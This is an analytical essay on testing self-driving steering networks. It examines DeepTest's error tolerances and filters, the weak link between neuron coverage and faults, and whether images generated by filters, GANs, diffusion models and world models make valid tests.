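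MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and the tester chooses λ. With a larger λ, the rule flags fewer images. The human steering angle was recorded for the original image, so the rule assumes that the driver would have steered the same way in fog.

Because the tolerance depends on the network's own mean squared error, a less accurate network is allowed larger deviations. Tian and colleagues measured an error of 0.10 for Epoch and 0.05 for Rambo, so Epoch can stray 1.4 times as far from the human angle before the rule flags it.

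The rule also ignores the network's output on the unaltered image. If that output was already just inside the limit, a tiny change can push it over, and the count then includes an error that the edit barely caused. An output could also swing from just inside the left limit to just inside the right limit, a change of almost twice the tolerance, without being flagged.

### How wide is the tolerance?

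The main results use λ = 5, and the reported "MSE" for Chauffeur is 0.06, so the largest squared difference in steering angle that passes is 5 × 0.06 = 0.30. The square root of that is about 0.548. Tian and colleagues say the angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees at the front wheels, so a difference of up to about 13.7 degrees passes.

That is a very large tolerance for a lane-keeping network. On a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase, a 13.7-degree error at the front wheels, held for one second at 10 metres per second, would move the car about 4 metres sideways, more than the width of a lane.

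But the 0.06 is almost certainly a root mean squared error with the wrong label. Udacity ranked the entries by RMSE. Oinar and Kim give Rambo's score as 0.056, and Ul Haq and colleagues give Chauffeur's as 0.058. Both round to the 0.06 that Tian and colleagues list as the reported "MSE". Tian and colleagues' own measurements seem to be mislabeled too, since the error function in the released code takes a square root at the end and the program prints the result as "mse". A true mean squared error of 0.06 would mean an RMSE of 0.245, far worse than the 0.133 that Oinar and Kim got from a plain DAVE-2 network on the same contest data.

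If 0.06 is the root mean squared error, the mean squared error is 0.06² = 0.0036. Five times that is 0.018, whose square root is 0.134, which gives a tolerance of about 3.4 degrees. If a driver steered 5 degrees to the right and the network steers 10 degrees to the right on the rainy copy, the 5-degree difference exceeds this narrow tolerance but falls within the wide one.

The tolerance DeepTest applied depends on whether its oracle used the printed 0.06 or a properly squared error. The script that would settle this belongs in a folder called "metamorphictesting", which is mentioned in the project's description but missing from the released files.

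Tian and colleagues also report an "MSE" of 0.41 for the flagged images and 0.035 for their originals, which is a clue but doesn't settle the question. If 0.41 is another root mislabelled as a mean square, the typical error on the flagged images is about 10 degrees. But under the wide tolerance at λ = 5, even Rambo, which has the tightest limit, could be flagged only for errors of at least 12.5 degrees. So either 0.41 is a true mean square, the tolerance was narrower, or the comparison used a smaller λ. The paper doesn't specify which λ it used there.

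Even the degrees are uncertain. Ul Haq and colleagues adopted the 25-degree scale from DeepTest but could not find it documented anywhere else, and Ul Haq and colleagues kept it in their later study on the same terms. The released code takes the labels for one of the two recordings from a field called "steering_wheel_angle" and does not divide them by 25. The field name suggests the angle of the steering wheel, and robotics software usually stores angles in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). A steering wheel typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels. On that reading, the tolerance at the front wheels would be much smaller:

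| | 0.06 is a mean squared error | 0.06 is a root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance in the data's own units | 0.55 | 0.134 |
| If 1 means 25° at the front wheels | 13.7° | 3.4° |
| If 1 means one radian at the steering wheel | 31°, or about 2° at the front wheels | 8°, or about 0.5° at the front wheels |

The most likely value on the paper's scale is 3.4 degrees. The possible values at the front wheels differ by a factor of more than 25, so it is hard to judge how dangerous a flagged output would have been.

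### A filter that removes the hardest light settings

When someone rotates a picture by 30 degrees, the human driver's angle may no longer be right for the new picture. To avoid false alarms of this kind, Tian and colleagues added a filter. For each transformation and setting, they computed the network's average error over the altered images and kept the setting only if

|MSE with this setting − MSE on the original images| ≤ ε

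In the main results, ε is 0.03. Suppose a network has an error of 0.06 on the original images and 0.10 on images brightened by 100. The difference, 0.04, exceeds ε, so the filter removes that setting and none of the network's errors at β = 100 are counted.

This filter makes sense for rotation, where a jump in the average error may mean that the human steering angle no longer applies. For brightness and contrast, it works against the purpose of the test. Brightening a picture doesn't change where the road goes, so a jump in the average error means the network is failing, and the filter discards the settings where the network fails most. DeepTest's brightness and contrast counts therefore cover only the settings that the network handled tolerably well on average.

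Tian and colleagues exempted fog and rain from the filter because the correct steering angle should stay the same in those conditions. The same argument applies to brightness. They exempted the guided search because its images combine several transformations, so an error can't be attributed to any one of them. As a result, the count includes large rotations. The released search scripts allow rotations of up to 30 degrees, which the paper gives as an example of a change that makes the correct steering angle hard to define.

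### The 6,339 flagged outputs

At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest flagged 6,339 outputs:

| | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 | 43 |
| Blur, translation, scaling, shear and rotation | 24 | 85 | 34 | 143 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

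Tian and colleagues swap two of these figures in the running text, reporting 4,448 errors for rain and 741 for fog. Both of their tables list 4,448 for fog, and the counts for the three networks add up to that total, so the tables are right.

Rambo's errors in fog make up 65% of the total, and without them the count would be 2,227. Tian and colleagues remark that some networks are more prone to certain errors but don't explain why fog affected Rambo so much. The reason may be that Rambo's input is the change between frames. A pixel that goes from 120 in one frame to 150 in the next changes by 30, and it still changes by 30 if both frames are 50 brighter, as long as nothing clips. This could be why Rambo has so few brightness errors. Fog that leaves 22% of the contrast would shrink the same change to about 7, so Rambo would have much less to steer by. Alternatively, if the Photoshop fog had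 a different pattern in each frame, it would have added differences unrelated to the road. A test on real foggy video could tell these explanations apart.

Chauffeur has 97 of the 144 brightness errors, which is surprising because its released code applies histogram equalization, which spreads out an image's brightness values according to their rank. Adding the same β to every pixel leaves the ranks unchanged, so without clipping Chauffeur would receive practically the same picture. Its brightness errors must therefore come mostly from clipping, which merges pixels that used to have different ranks, or from images that it already got wrong before brightening. The published rule doesn't exclude such images, and one of them could produce a flag at several brightness settings.

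If the 820 flagged outputs come from the 1,339 images that the guided search generated, 61% of those images led to an error. That share is 77% for Rambo, 35% for Chauffeur and 29% for Epoch. Artificial motion between Rambo's frames could explain part of its higher share. The tables don't list how many images were tested under the other conditions, so those error counts can't be converted into failure rates.

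Nor do the counts rank the dangers. Fog and rain together have 5,189 errors and brightness and contrast only 187, but the filter applied to brightness and contrast and not to fog or rain. At λ = 5, widening ε from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the count for all the single transformations from 95 to 641. The choice of λ matters even more:

| λ | Single transformations (ε = 0.03) | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Total |
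|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Tian and colleagues write that DeepTest found thousands of errors, which is true at every tolerance λ in the table. Single transformations produce most of the flagged errors at λ = 1 but almost none at λ = 10, where fog accounts for 81% of the total. Rambo's fog errors must include many large ones, since their count falls so slowly as the tolerance widens. Most of the errors from single transformations are only slightly over the limit at λ = 1.

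One cell in the paper's full table is clearly a misprint. It lists 4,884 failures for single transformations at λ = 4 and ε = 0.05, the same number as in the fog column beside it. The count at λ = 3 is only 3,376, and every output that fails at λ = 4 also fails at λ = 3, so the count at λ = 4 can't be higher. The misprint doesn't affect the 6,339 figure.

### Checking the flags by hand

Tian and colleagues manually checked the flagged images and judged 130 to be false positives, meaning the network's output was safe. Of these, 46 came from the guided search, 34 from fog, 27 from single transformations and 23 from rain. Rambo accounted for 90, Chauffeur for 26 and Epoch for 14.

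The 130 false alarms are 2% of all the flags, but the rate varies with the type of edit. It is 8% for single transformations, 6% for the guided search, 3% for rain and less than 1% for fog. Fog lowers the overall rate because it makes up 70% of the flags. Single transformations have the highest rate even though the filter was meant to remove their false alarms.

The four researchers were judging the output of their own tool, and they call the check subjective and approximate. They reached agreement on every case, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed at first. They judged still pictures, which don't show whether the car would have left its lane. They checked only the outputs that DeepTest had flagged, so nobody knows how many dangerous steering angles stayed within the tolerance.

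## Does activating more neurons find more failures?

DeepTest's search keeps an altered image if it activates a neuron that no earlier image activated. The idea comes from code coverage in ordinary software testing. A line that no test has run may contain a bug, and a developer can read that line and write a test for it. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, state the assumption behind the method, which is that as tests cover more code, they expose more bugs, developers fix them, and the software improves.

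The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage holds only if activating more neurons exercises more of the network's behaviour and exposes more faults. Neither is obvious, because a line of code either runs or doesn't, whereas a network's answer may depend on the whole pattern of outputs in a layer.

### Coverage in a network of five neurons

Suppose a tester runs a network with one layer of five neurons on two images. As in DeepTest, the tester rescales the layer's outputs for each image to run from 0 to 1 and counts a neuron as active if its rescaled output is above 0.2.

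| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, output | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Clear day, rescaled | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Dusk, output | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Dusk, rescaled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |

The clear image activates neurons 3, 4 and 5, so coverage is 60%. The dusk image adds neuron 1, which brings coverage to 80%. A third image that activates neuron 2 would bring it to 100%. But five neurons can be on or off in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and three images show at most three of them. If the network fails only when neurons 2 and 5 are active together, the tests could reach full coverage without triggering the failure.

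The score also depends heavily on the threshold. The clear image alone covers 80% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 20% at 0.75. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that unaltered road images covered 78% of the neurons in a DAVE-2 steering network at a threshold of 0, 13% at 0.2 and 0.7% at 0.75.

Published coverage figures vary just as widely. In *DeepXplore*, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can cover close to 100% of neurons, and that unusual cases still produced errors after coverage was complete.

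### DeepTest's own evidence

Tian and colleagues argued that coverage, the share of neurons an image activates, reflects how varied a network's behaviour is. They compared each image's coverage with the steering angle using Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the images by coverage and by angle, and gives 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch.

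All three correlations are statistically significant, but with enough images even a very weak correlation is. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 1% for Chauffeur and Rambo and 61% for Epoch. Coverage also differed between left and right turns, but the difference was negligible for Chauffeur and Rambo and small for Epoch. So only the results for Epoch give the argument real support.

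Even Epoch's result is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't state whether the correlation used the signed steering angle, which is positive for left turns in the results, or only its size. A signed correlation of 0.78 would mean that coverage rises from right turns to left turns, but the separate test of direction found lower coverage on left turns. The correlation therefore more likely used only the size, which is the sharpness of the turn. Either way, it doesn't measure whether the steering was correct, so a network that steered perfectly through every bend could have the same correlation.

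The guided search nearly doubled the coverage of Chauffeur's image-processing part. Since the search keeps only images that raise coverage, this shows that it works as designed, but not that raising coverage helps find failures. To test that, Tian and colleagues would have needed to count the failures from the guided images and from the same number of images made by combining the same kinds of edits at random, which they didn't do. The guided images may also cause errors simply because their combined edits distort them more.

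The published tables do allow one rough comparison. For Epoch, they give both the typical rise in activated neurons that each transformation caused and the number of outputs that DeepTest flagged:

| Transformation | Rise in activated neurons | Flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Shear | 398% | 0 |
| Brightness | 269% | 32 |
| Rotation | 193% | 13 |
| Contrast | 179% | 12 |
| Translation | 155% | 35 |
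| Scaling | 93% | 10 |
| Blur | 21% | 27 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with seven pairs. DeepTest's filter also complicates the comparison, because it drops the settings that raise a network's average error most and may have dropped every shear setting. The table gives no sign that edits that activate more neurons produce more errors, but it can't rule it out.

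### Finer measures

Because neuron coverage is crude, researchers began measuring neuron activity in more detail. DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Yan, Tao and colleagues describe, starts from the lowest and highest output each neuron gave on the training data. One criterion divides that range into equal sections and measures the share that the tests reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10, split into five sections, and the tests produce outputs of 1, 3 and 12, they reach two sections, or 40%. The 12 lies outside the range, so it counts towards a separate criterion called boundary coverage. Other criteria track which neurons are the most active in their layer.

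Surprise adequacy compares all the outputs in a layer with those that the training images produced. An image is surprising if its outputs are far from those of every training image, or unlikely given their distribution. A good set of tests should contain images at many levels of surprise, up to a limit, because an image of pure noise would be very surprising but useless as a test. *NPC* (2022) introduced neuron path coverage, an attempt to recover the network's decision logic as a set of paths, similar to the paths through a program.

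Neural Coverage, or NLC, appeared in 2023 and does away with thresholds. For each layer it calculates the covariance of every pair of neurons, a number that is large when their outputs vary widely and together. It then averages the absolute values:

NLC of a layer = (1/m²) · Σ |covariance of neurons i and j|

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer. The sum runs over all pairs of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself, which gives that neuron's variance. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. NLC's designers reported that it outperformed the earlier criteria.

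### Testing the link to failures

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran one of the largest studies, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each in three ways using small image changes calculated to fool it, and retrained it on the results, which gave 100 networks in total. They compared coverage with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an image must change before the network's answer can change. Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively with the score, between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust.

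That comparison is only indirectly relevant to DeepTest, because Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through different networks, whereas a tester has one network and wants to choose between sets of images. In a second, more relevant analysis, they looked at whether the retraining images that raised coverage most also made the networks more robust, and for almost every criterion they found no correlation.

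Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attacks, which search for small pixel changes that make a network fail, by adding a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons. They produced 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, two of which steer a car on Udacity data. For the steering networks, they divided the output into 2-degree steps.

Testing eight networks with two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of images that caused a failure. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive correlations came from the same digit-recognition network under the same attack, and that combination gave −0.67 when the threshold was 0. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

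The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on the coverage term grew from 0 to 100,000. Part of that fall is expected, because adding a second goal to a search makes the first harder to meet. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using coverage as a goal in this kind of search, but weaker evidence that coverage is useless for comparing tests made in other ways.

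Higher coverage also made behaviour less varied. In one test that began with equal numbers of each handwritten digit, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to classify 45% of the images as "8". Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran DeepTest's released code and again found no strong positive correlation between coverage and failures. Many of the road images the code generated were completely white.

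Another weakness of this research is that it counts wrong answers, and a thousand of them may share one cause. Rambo's 4,112 errors in DeepTest's fog may be an example. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, grouped a classifier's misclassified images by similarity and counted each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one group at a time. The networks then got 67% and 69% of that group's remaining images right, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups.

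They also measured the diversity of the images without running the network under test. A separate, already trained network turned each image into a list of features, and they defined a set's diversity as the squared volume that these lists span. With two features, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1, so their diversity is 1. Images at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are nearly alike and span an area of 0.1, so their diversity is 0.01.

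Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, for six combinations of network and dataset. That made 30 settings in which a measure could correlate with the number of faults:

| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Diversity (volume) | 30 of 30 |
| Sections of each neuron's range | 5 of 30 |
| Most active neurons in each layer | 4 of 30 |
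| Surprise, by likelihood | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Outputs above the training range | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise, by distance | 0 of 30 |

The seven coverage measures reached significance in 18 of 210 settings, where chance alone would give about five. Diversity did far better, although its correlations were modest, around 0.3. This result calls for caution because the same feature network supplied both the diversity score and the groups that count as faults. The researchers checked for a related bias by grouping whole test sets, including correctly classified images, and found no sign of it, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. In early experiments they had counted individual wrong answers instead of groups, and neither diversity nor coverage correlated with them. Diversity therefore seems to help find different faults rather than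 more errors. All of these networks classify small pictures, so the result has yet to be shown for steering.

### What must a coverage measure do?

The dispute turned to NLC in January 2026, when Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC isn't a coverage criterion because it lacks three properties such a criterion needs. Adding a test should never lower the score, the order of the tests should not affect the score, and the score should have a known maximum so that a tester can tell when to stop.

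Their example uses one neuron, for which NLC is the variance of its output. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, even though the original tests are still included. NLC's designers had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order in which the tests run. If the ±5 tests run first, the score starts at 25 and the ±10 tests raise it to 62.5, so all four are kept. If the ±10 tests run first, the score is 100 and the ±5 tests are ignored.

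Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times for each of three networks. Scores varied by up to 4% on small pictures and up to 10.4% on larger ones. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the measure mostly reflects that layer, although it is meant to represent all of them.

Kim and colleagues also object to the evidence for NLC. Its designers ranked sets of images in advance by how diverse or how good at revealing faults they should be, then checked which criterion reproduced the ranking. They ranked the ordinary test set above a set of slightly perturbed images that the network still classifies correctly. When Kim and colleagues planted 101 artificial faults in networks, the perturbed images detected 46 and the ordinary ones 44. That difference is too small to show that perturbed images are better, but it undermines a ranking that assumes they are worse.

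Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, two of the five critics, helped create surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but this does not affect the arithmetic in the critics' example. However, plain neuron coverage has all three properties the critics ask for, and it still failed to predict faults in the experiments above. The properties make a score usable for tracking testing progress, but they do not ensure that a higher score is meaningful.

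### The case for keeping coverage

According to Kim and colleagues, NLC's designers hold that coverage of a network need not behave like coverage of code, and that testers should push the score as high as they can. The critics partly agree. They accept that NLC could guide a tool that generates tests, and they call the designers' experiment with this use properly designed. NLC's potential to guide test generation is the best remaining argument for the newer measures, and the critique does not refute it.

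A second defence of neuron coverage is that programmers still use code coverage even though, as Harel-Canada and colleagues point out, it predicts bugs poorly. But they use it mainly to find what they have not tested. If an unexecuted line turns out to be the code for emergency braking, a programmer can read it and write the missing test. An inactive neuron usually has no meaning that a tester can read in this way, so the tester learns little from knowing which one it is.

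Coverage-guided tools may also find failures that other methods miss. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiments of Yan, Tao and colleagues on four datasets and nine networks. A direct search, which calculates how each pixel affects the error and changes the pixel accordingly, found more failures than a coverage-guided tool. But retraining a network on the failures from one method did not repair the failures from the other.

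That is a reason to run both kinds of tool, but the failures may not be due to coverage, since the tool's random edits might find the same ones with the coverage score switched off. Yang and colleagues also found that retraining networks on generated images that raised coverage improved them no more than retraining on images from the same tool that didn't raise it. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that the failures credited to high coverage came instead from the search for adversarial images.

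### What can guide the search instead?

The most direct alternative is to guide the search by steering error instead of neuron activation. DeepTest could keep an altered image when the steering error grows, then alter that image further. This search would probably return many versions of the same failure, so the tool could diversify its results by rejecting images whose features are close to those it already has.

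Testers with many unlabelled road images can also use uncertainty to decide which to check first, starting with those for which the network's output is most uncertain. A classifier's probabilities give a rough measure of uncertainty, but a steering network that outputs a single angle gives none, so the tester needs a substitute, such as the spread of angles from several networks. DeepXplore similarly searches for inputs on which networks disagree.

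None of these guides keeps the images realistic. A search that rewards only large steering errors can succeed by whitening the whole picture, and so can one that rewards coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore recommend searching for failures, natural-looking images and a balanced spread of outputs together. For a steering network, that spread would include bends in both directions as well as straight road.

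## Are generated images and their pass rules valid tests?

Many of the road images that Harel-Canada and colleagues generated with DeepTest's code were completely white. A steering error on a white image is little evidence of how a system drives in bright light, so flagging it as a failure is a false alarm. A wrong pass rule can also cause false alarms on valid images, for example if it demands the same speed in fog as in sunshine.

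Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, distinguish valid images from realistic ones. An image is valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. A digitally altered image of a dog may look very odd and still be valid for a task that labels animals. If a tester reuses the answer for the original image, the edit must also leave that answer unchanged. In a steering test, for example, the altered image must show the same road.

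### Valid images with the wrong label

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators, including DeepXplore, on three image classifiers and asked 220 people what the images showed, with two people judging each image. For photographs of house numbers, every test started from a "5", but on average only 38% of the valid images still showed a "5". The classifiers had given a different answer for all the valid images, so most of these apparent failures were false alarms. Sinvad, which alters an image's compressed code and has a generative network redraw it, did worst. People judged 90% of its house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit.

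Two automatic validators agreed with people 78% of the time on whether a generated image was valid. Each uses a network trained to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, and rejects any image the network rebuilds badly. The validators were too strict with DeepXplore's handwritten digits, accepting 35% when people accepted 81%, and too lenient with Sinvad's 20 pizza photographs, accepting all of them when people accepted 60%.

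These rates come from classifiers and don't carry over to steering. The validators' weakness still affects steering tests, because the validators measure how far an image is from the training data. If a network has trained only on sunny roads, such a validator may reject a real photograph of fog.

### Filters and game engines

Brightness shifts and contrast gains, the simplest generators, leave every object where it was, so the steering angle still applies unless clipping erases the lane line. Photo-editing filters for fog and rain also leave the road in place, but they imitate the weather poorly. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepTest's fog as a dimmed picture mixed with smoke and its rain as lines drawn over the image, although real rain tends to wet the glass and blur the view. The paper concludes that a tester can't easily tell whether an error comes from the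 network or from the test. Tian and colleagues did not measure how realistic either effect is, and they accept that real weather may not reproduce their pictures exactly because it depends on factors such as the sun's position and raindrop size.

A driving simulator starts from a three-dimensional model of the road instead of a photograph. The model includes the distance to every surface and the position of the lane, so the simulator can thicken fog with distance without moving the road. But game engines offer only the conditions that their developers built, and adding one takes considerable work, as Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. The rendered images also differ from real camera images.

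### Weather learned from two videos

DeepRoad generates snow and rain with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The GAN trains on real footage and doesn't need pictures of the same street in sun and in snow. One encoder turns sunny images into a code for their content, and another does the same for snowy images. Each kind of weather has its own generator, which turns the code back into a picture. To add snow, DeepRoad encodes a sunny image and decodes it with the snow generator.

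Training penalises three things:

1. an image that changes when a network encodes it and then decodes it in the same weather,
2. a generated image that the second network can recognise as fake,
3. an image that changes when it goes from sun to snow and back.

The third penalty makes the networks less likely to lose objects, but doesn't prevent it. In the later conference version, Zhang and colleagues concede that trees or cars may go missing. They also had no good measure of realism, so they printed examples for readers to judge.

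The networks learned each kind of weather from 1,000 frames of a single YouTube video. The snow video was 29 minutes long, and the rain video, which the preprint lists as "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr", was 69 minutes long. The researchers removed frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen, because the wipers would have spoiled the generated images. The generated rain images therefore show hard rain as it looked in one video, without the wipers that a camera behind a windscreen would record.

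DeepRoad flags an image if the network's steering angle differs from its own angle on the sunny original by more than a chosen bound. It tested three entries from the Udacity contest:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

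All of Autumn's flagged steering changes in rain exceed even the 40-degree bound, which looks more like one shared malfunction than thousands of separate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent movement of the image between frames. DeepRoad converts each frame separately, so if the rain texture jumps between frames, Autumn receives movement unrelated to the road.

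The conference version adds a check, meant to run in the car, that rejects images too far from the training data. On real footage, with a distance threshold of 2.5, it rejected all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The check is useful for warning a driver, but a tester who used it to filter generated images would throw out the most realistic rain.

### Repainting everything except the road

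Diffusion models are networks that turn noise into a picture step by step, usually guided by a text description. Baresi and colleagues used them to change a simulator's images while four lane-keeping networks drove in it. They compared three strategies. Instruction-editing changes the whole picture according to a command. Inpainting keeps the road and repaints the rest. Refinement starts from the inpainted picture, adds some noise and redraws all of it so the old and new parts fit together.

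| Strategy | Input besides the image | What it keeps | Images rejected | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | A command, such as "change season to autumn" | No protected area | About 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | A description and a map of the road pixels | The road pixels | Under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | A description, the road map and the outlines in the original image | The outlines, roughly | 12% | 92 |

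The failures are collisions and lane departures, totaled across the four networks. The rejections are automatic. Another network marks the road in the original and altered images, and the tool discards the altered image if the two marked roads match by less than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the check had accepted, and asked whether the road was the same. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs. The check had accepted 51 of these, but people judged that 3 of the 51 showed a different road. The researchers report a 3% error rate because they divide by all 87 pairs, but the rate among accepted pairs is 6%. The check had also rejected 16 pairs that people judged to show the same road.

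In a second survey, participants rated the realism of single images from 1 to 5. They rated refinement the most realistic and instruction-editing the least, yet instruction-editing produced 69% of the failures. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the odd-looking images may have misled the networks or may have been further from the training data.

Their results allow a partial check. Instruction-editing led to 35 failures when they requested conditions close to the training images (sunny, summer and afternoon), compared with 252 for dust storm, forest and night. Most of the failures therefore depended on the requested condition, not on editing alone. But a larger change of scene can also make the model distort the picture more, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 252 would happen on real roads in those conditions.

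Diffusion took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames could look quite different, so Baresi and colleagues trained a faster network to copy the results in about 12 milliseconds. The simulator still moved the car, so a departure from the lane was physically consistent within the simulation. In another trial with InterFuser, a system that combines cameras and lidar, the altered images led to 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions. The lidar data were unchanged, although a real dust storm would also scatter laser light.

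*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also uses diffusion to alter simulator images. It tells the model to avoid "low quality, distorted, cartoonish, unrealistic" content, but this instruction doesn't measure how realistic the images are.

### Generated driving video

The newest generators produce video. Many are world models, networks that predict what a car's sensors will record next, given what the car does. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) lists several, including the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data from driving inputs, a scene layout and a written description.

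*DriveCtrl* (2026) proposes using a language model to score a video's realism, based partly on whether events are physically plausible and consistent over time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Drive&Gen*, instead test whether a driving model plans the same path on a generated clip as on a real one. Their generator receives the road map, the positions of other road users, the car's own movement, the weather and the angle of the sun. For each scene, they take ten planned paths from the real clip and ten from its generated copy, and measure the distance between the two groups. They then shuffle the 20 paths into new groups 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a larger distance than the original grouping, the generated clip fails.

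| Generated clip | Visual distance from real video | Scenes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the real clip | 39.9 | 69.6% |
| Positions of other road users withheld | 39.0 | 55.3% |
| Rain added | 151 | 69.3% |
| Changed to night | 493 | 67.7% |

The visual distance, a standard score for which lower is better, barely changes when the other cars are in the wrong places, but the planning test detects the error. The generator also has a problem when nothing is supposed to change. About 95% of scenes would pass the planning test if real and generated clips were interchangeable, but only 70% do. A rule that plans must stay the same could therefore raise false alarms in many scenes before the tester adds any weather.

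Rain and night hardly lower the pass rate. The planner may be robust to them, or the clips, which are 128 pixels wide and less than two seconds long, may not show enough of the rain or darkness. The test also relies on Wang and colleagues' assumption that good driving is mostly independent of weather. A planner that rightly slows down in rain would fail a clip with realistic rain.

When a network drives inside a generated world, that world must also respond correctly to the network's steering. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with the better-looking video followed the commanded actions less well. Such models usually learn from recordings of normal driving, which include few examples of a car drifting out of its lane, and a failure test needs to show such events.

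Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each building on the one before:

- The video looks real.
- The video changes when the car's actions change.
- The makers state the conditions and the length of simulation for which the model is valid, and the model refuses inputs outside them.
- Testers can tell whether the simulated world or the driving system caused a failure.
- Good results in the generated world go with good results on real roads.

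So far they have measured the first two levels and part of the third. Their proposal is a standard to aim for, and they have not yet shown that these levels are sufficient or in the right order.

### When the same steering is the wrong answer

A rule that requires the same steering in fog is sensible for a gentle bend, but a rule that requires the same planned positions would flag a careful plan as an error. Fog doesn't change the curve, and a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase needs its front wheels turned about half a degree to follow one with a radius of 300 metres. Fog can, however, change the safe speed. At 90 km/h, with a one-second reaction time, a car needs about 68 metres to stop on a dry road, so it should slow down if the driver can see only 50 metres. At 43 km/h, it could stop in about 42 metres even on a wet road, with 12 metres for the reaction and 30 for braking at the wet-road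 friction that Vassilev and colleagues use, a third of the dry value. After five seconds, the slower plan puts the car 60 metres down the road, while the original plan puts it at 125 metres.

The rule is also not a valid test when fog hides the road completely. Suppose a network outputs 0 degrees for any white image. On a straight road this matches its answer in clear air, so it passes although it has no information about the road. On a bend it fails, but no network could find the right angle from that image. The system should warn the driver and slow down, but a steering rule tests for neither.

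Stricter rules raise more false alarms and looser ones miss more faults, but even the strictest comparison misses an error that is the same in both images:

| Rule | Possible false alarm | Possible missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| The angle must be identical before and after the edit | It moves from 5° to 5.5° in a wide lane | It is 0° both times in a bend that needs 5° |
| The angle may change by up to 10° | The generator has straightened a sharp bend | It moves from 5° right to 4° left |
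| The angle must be within a tolerance of the human driver's | The driver was swerving round a pothole | It is slightly off, on a very narrow road |
| The planned speed must not rise when fog is added | It rises from 20 to 21 km/h | It stays at 90 km/h in dense fog |

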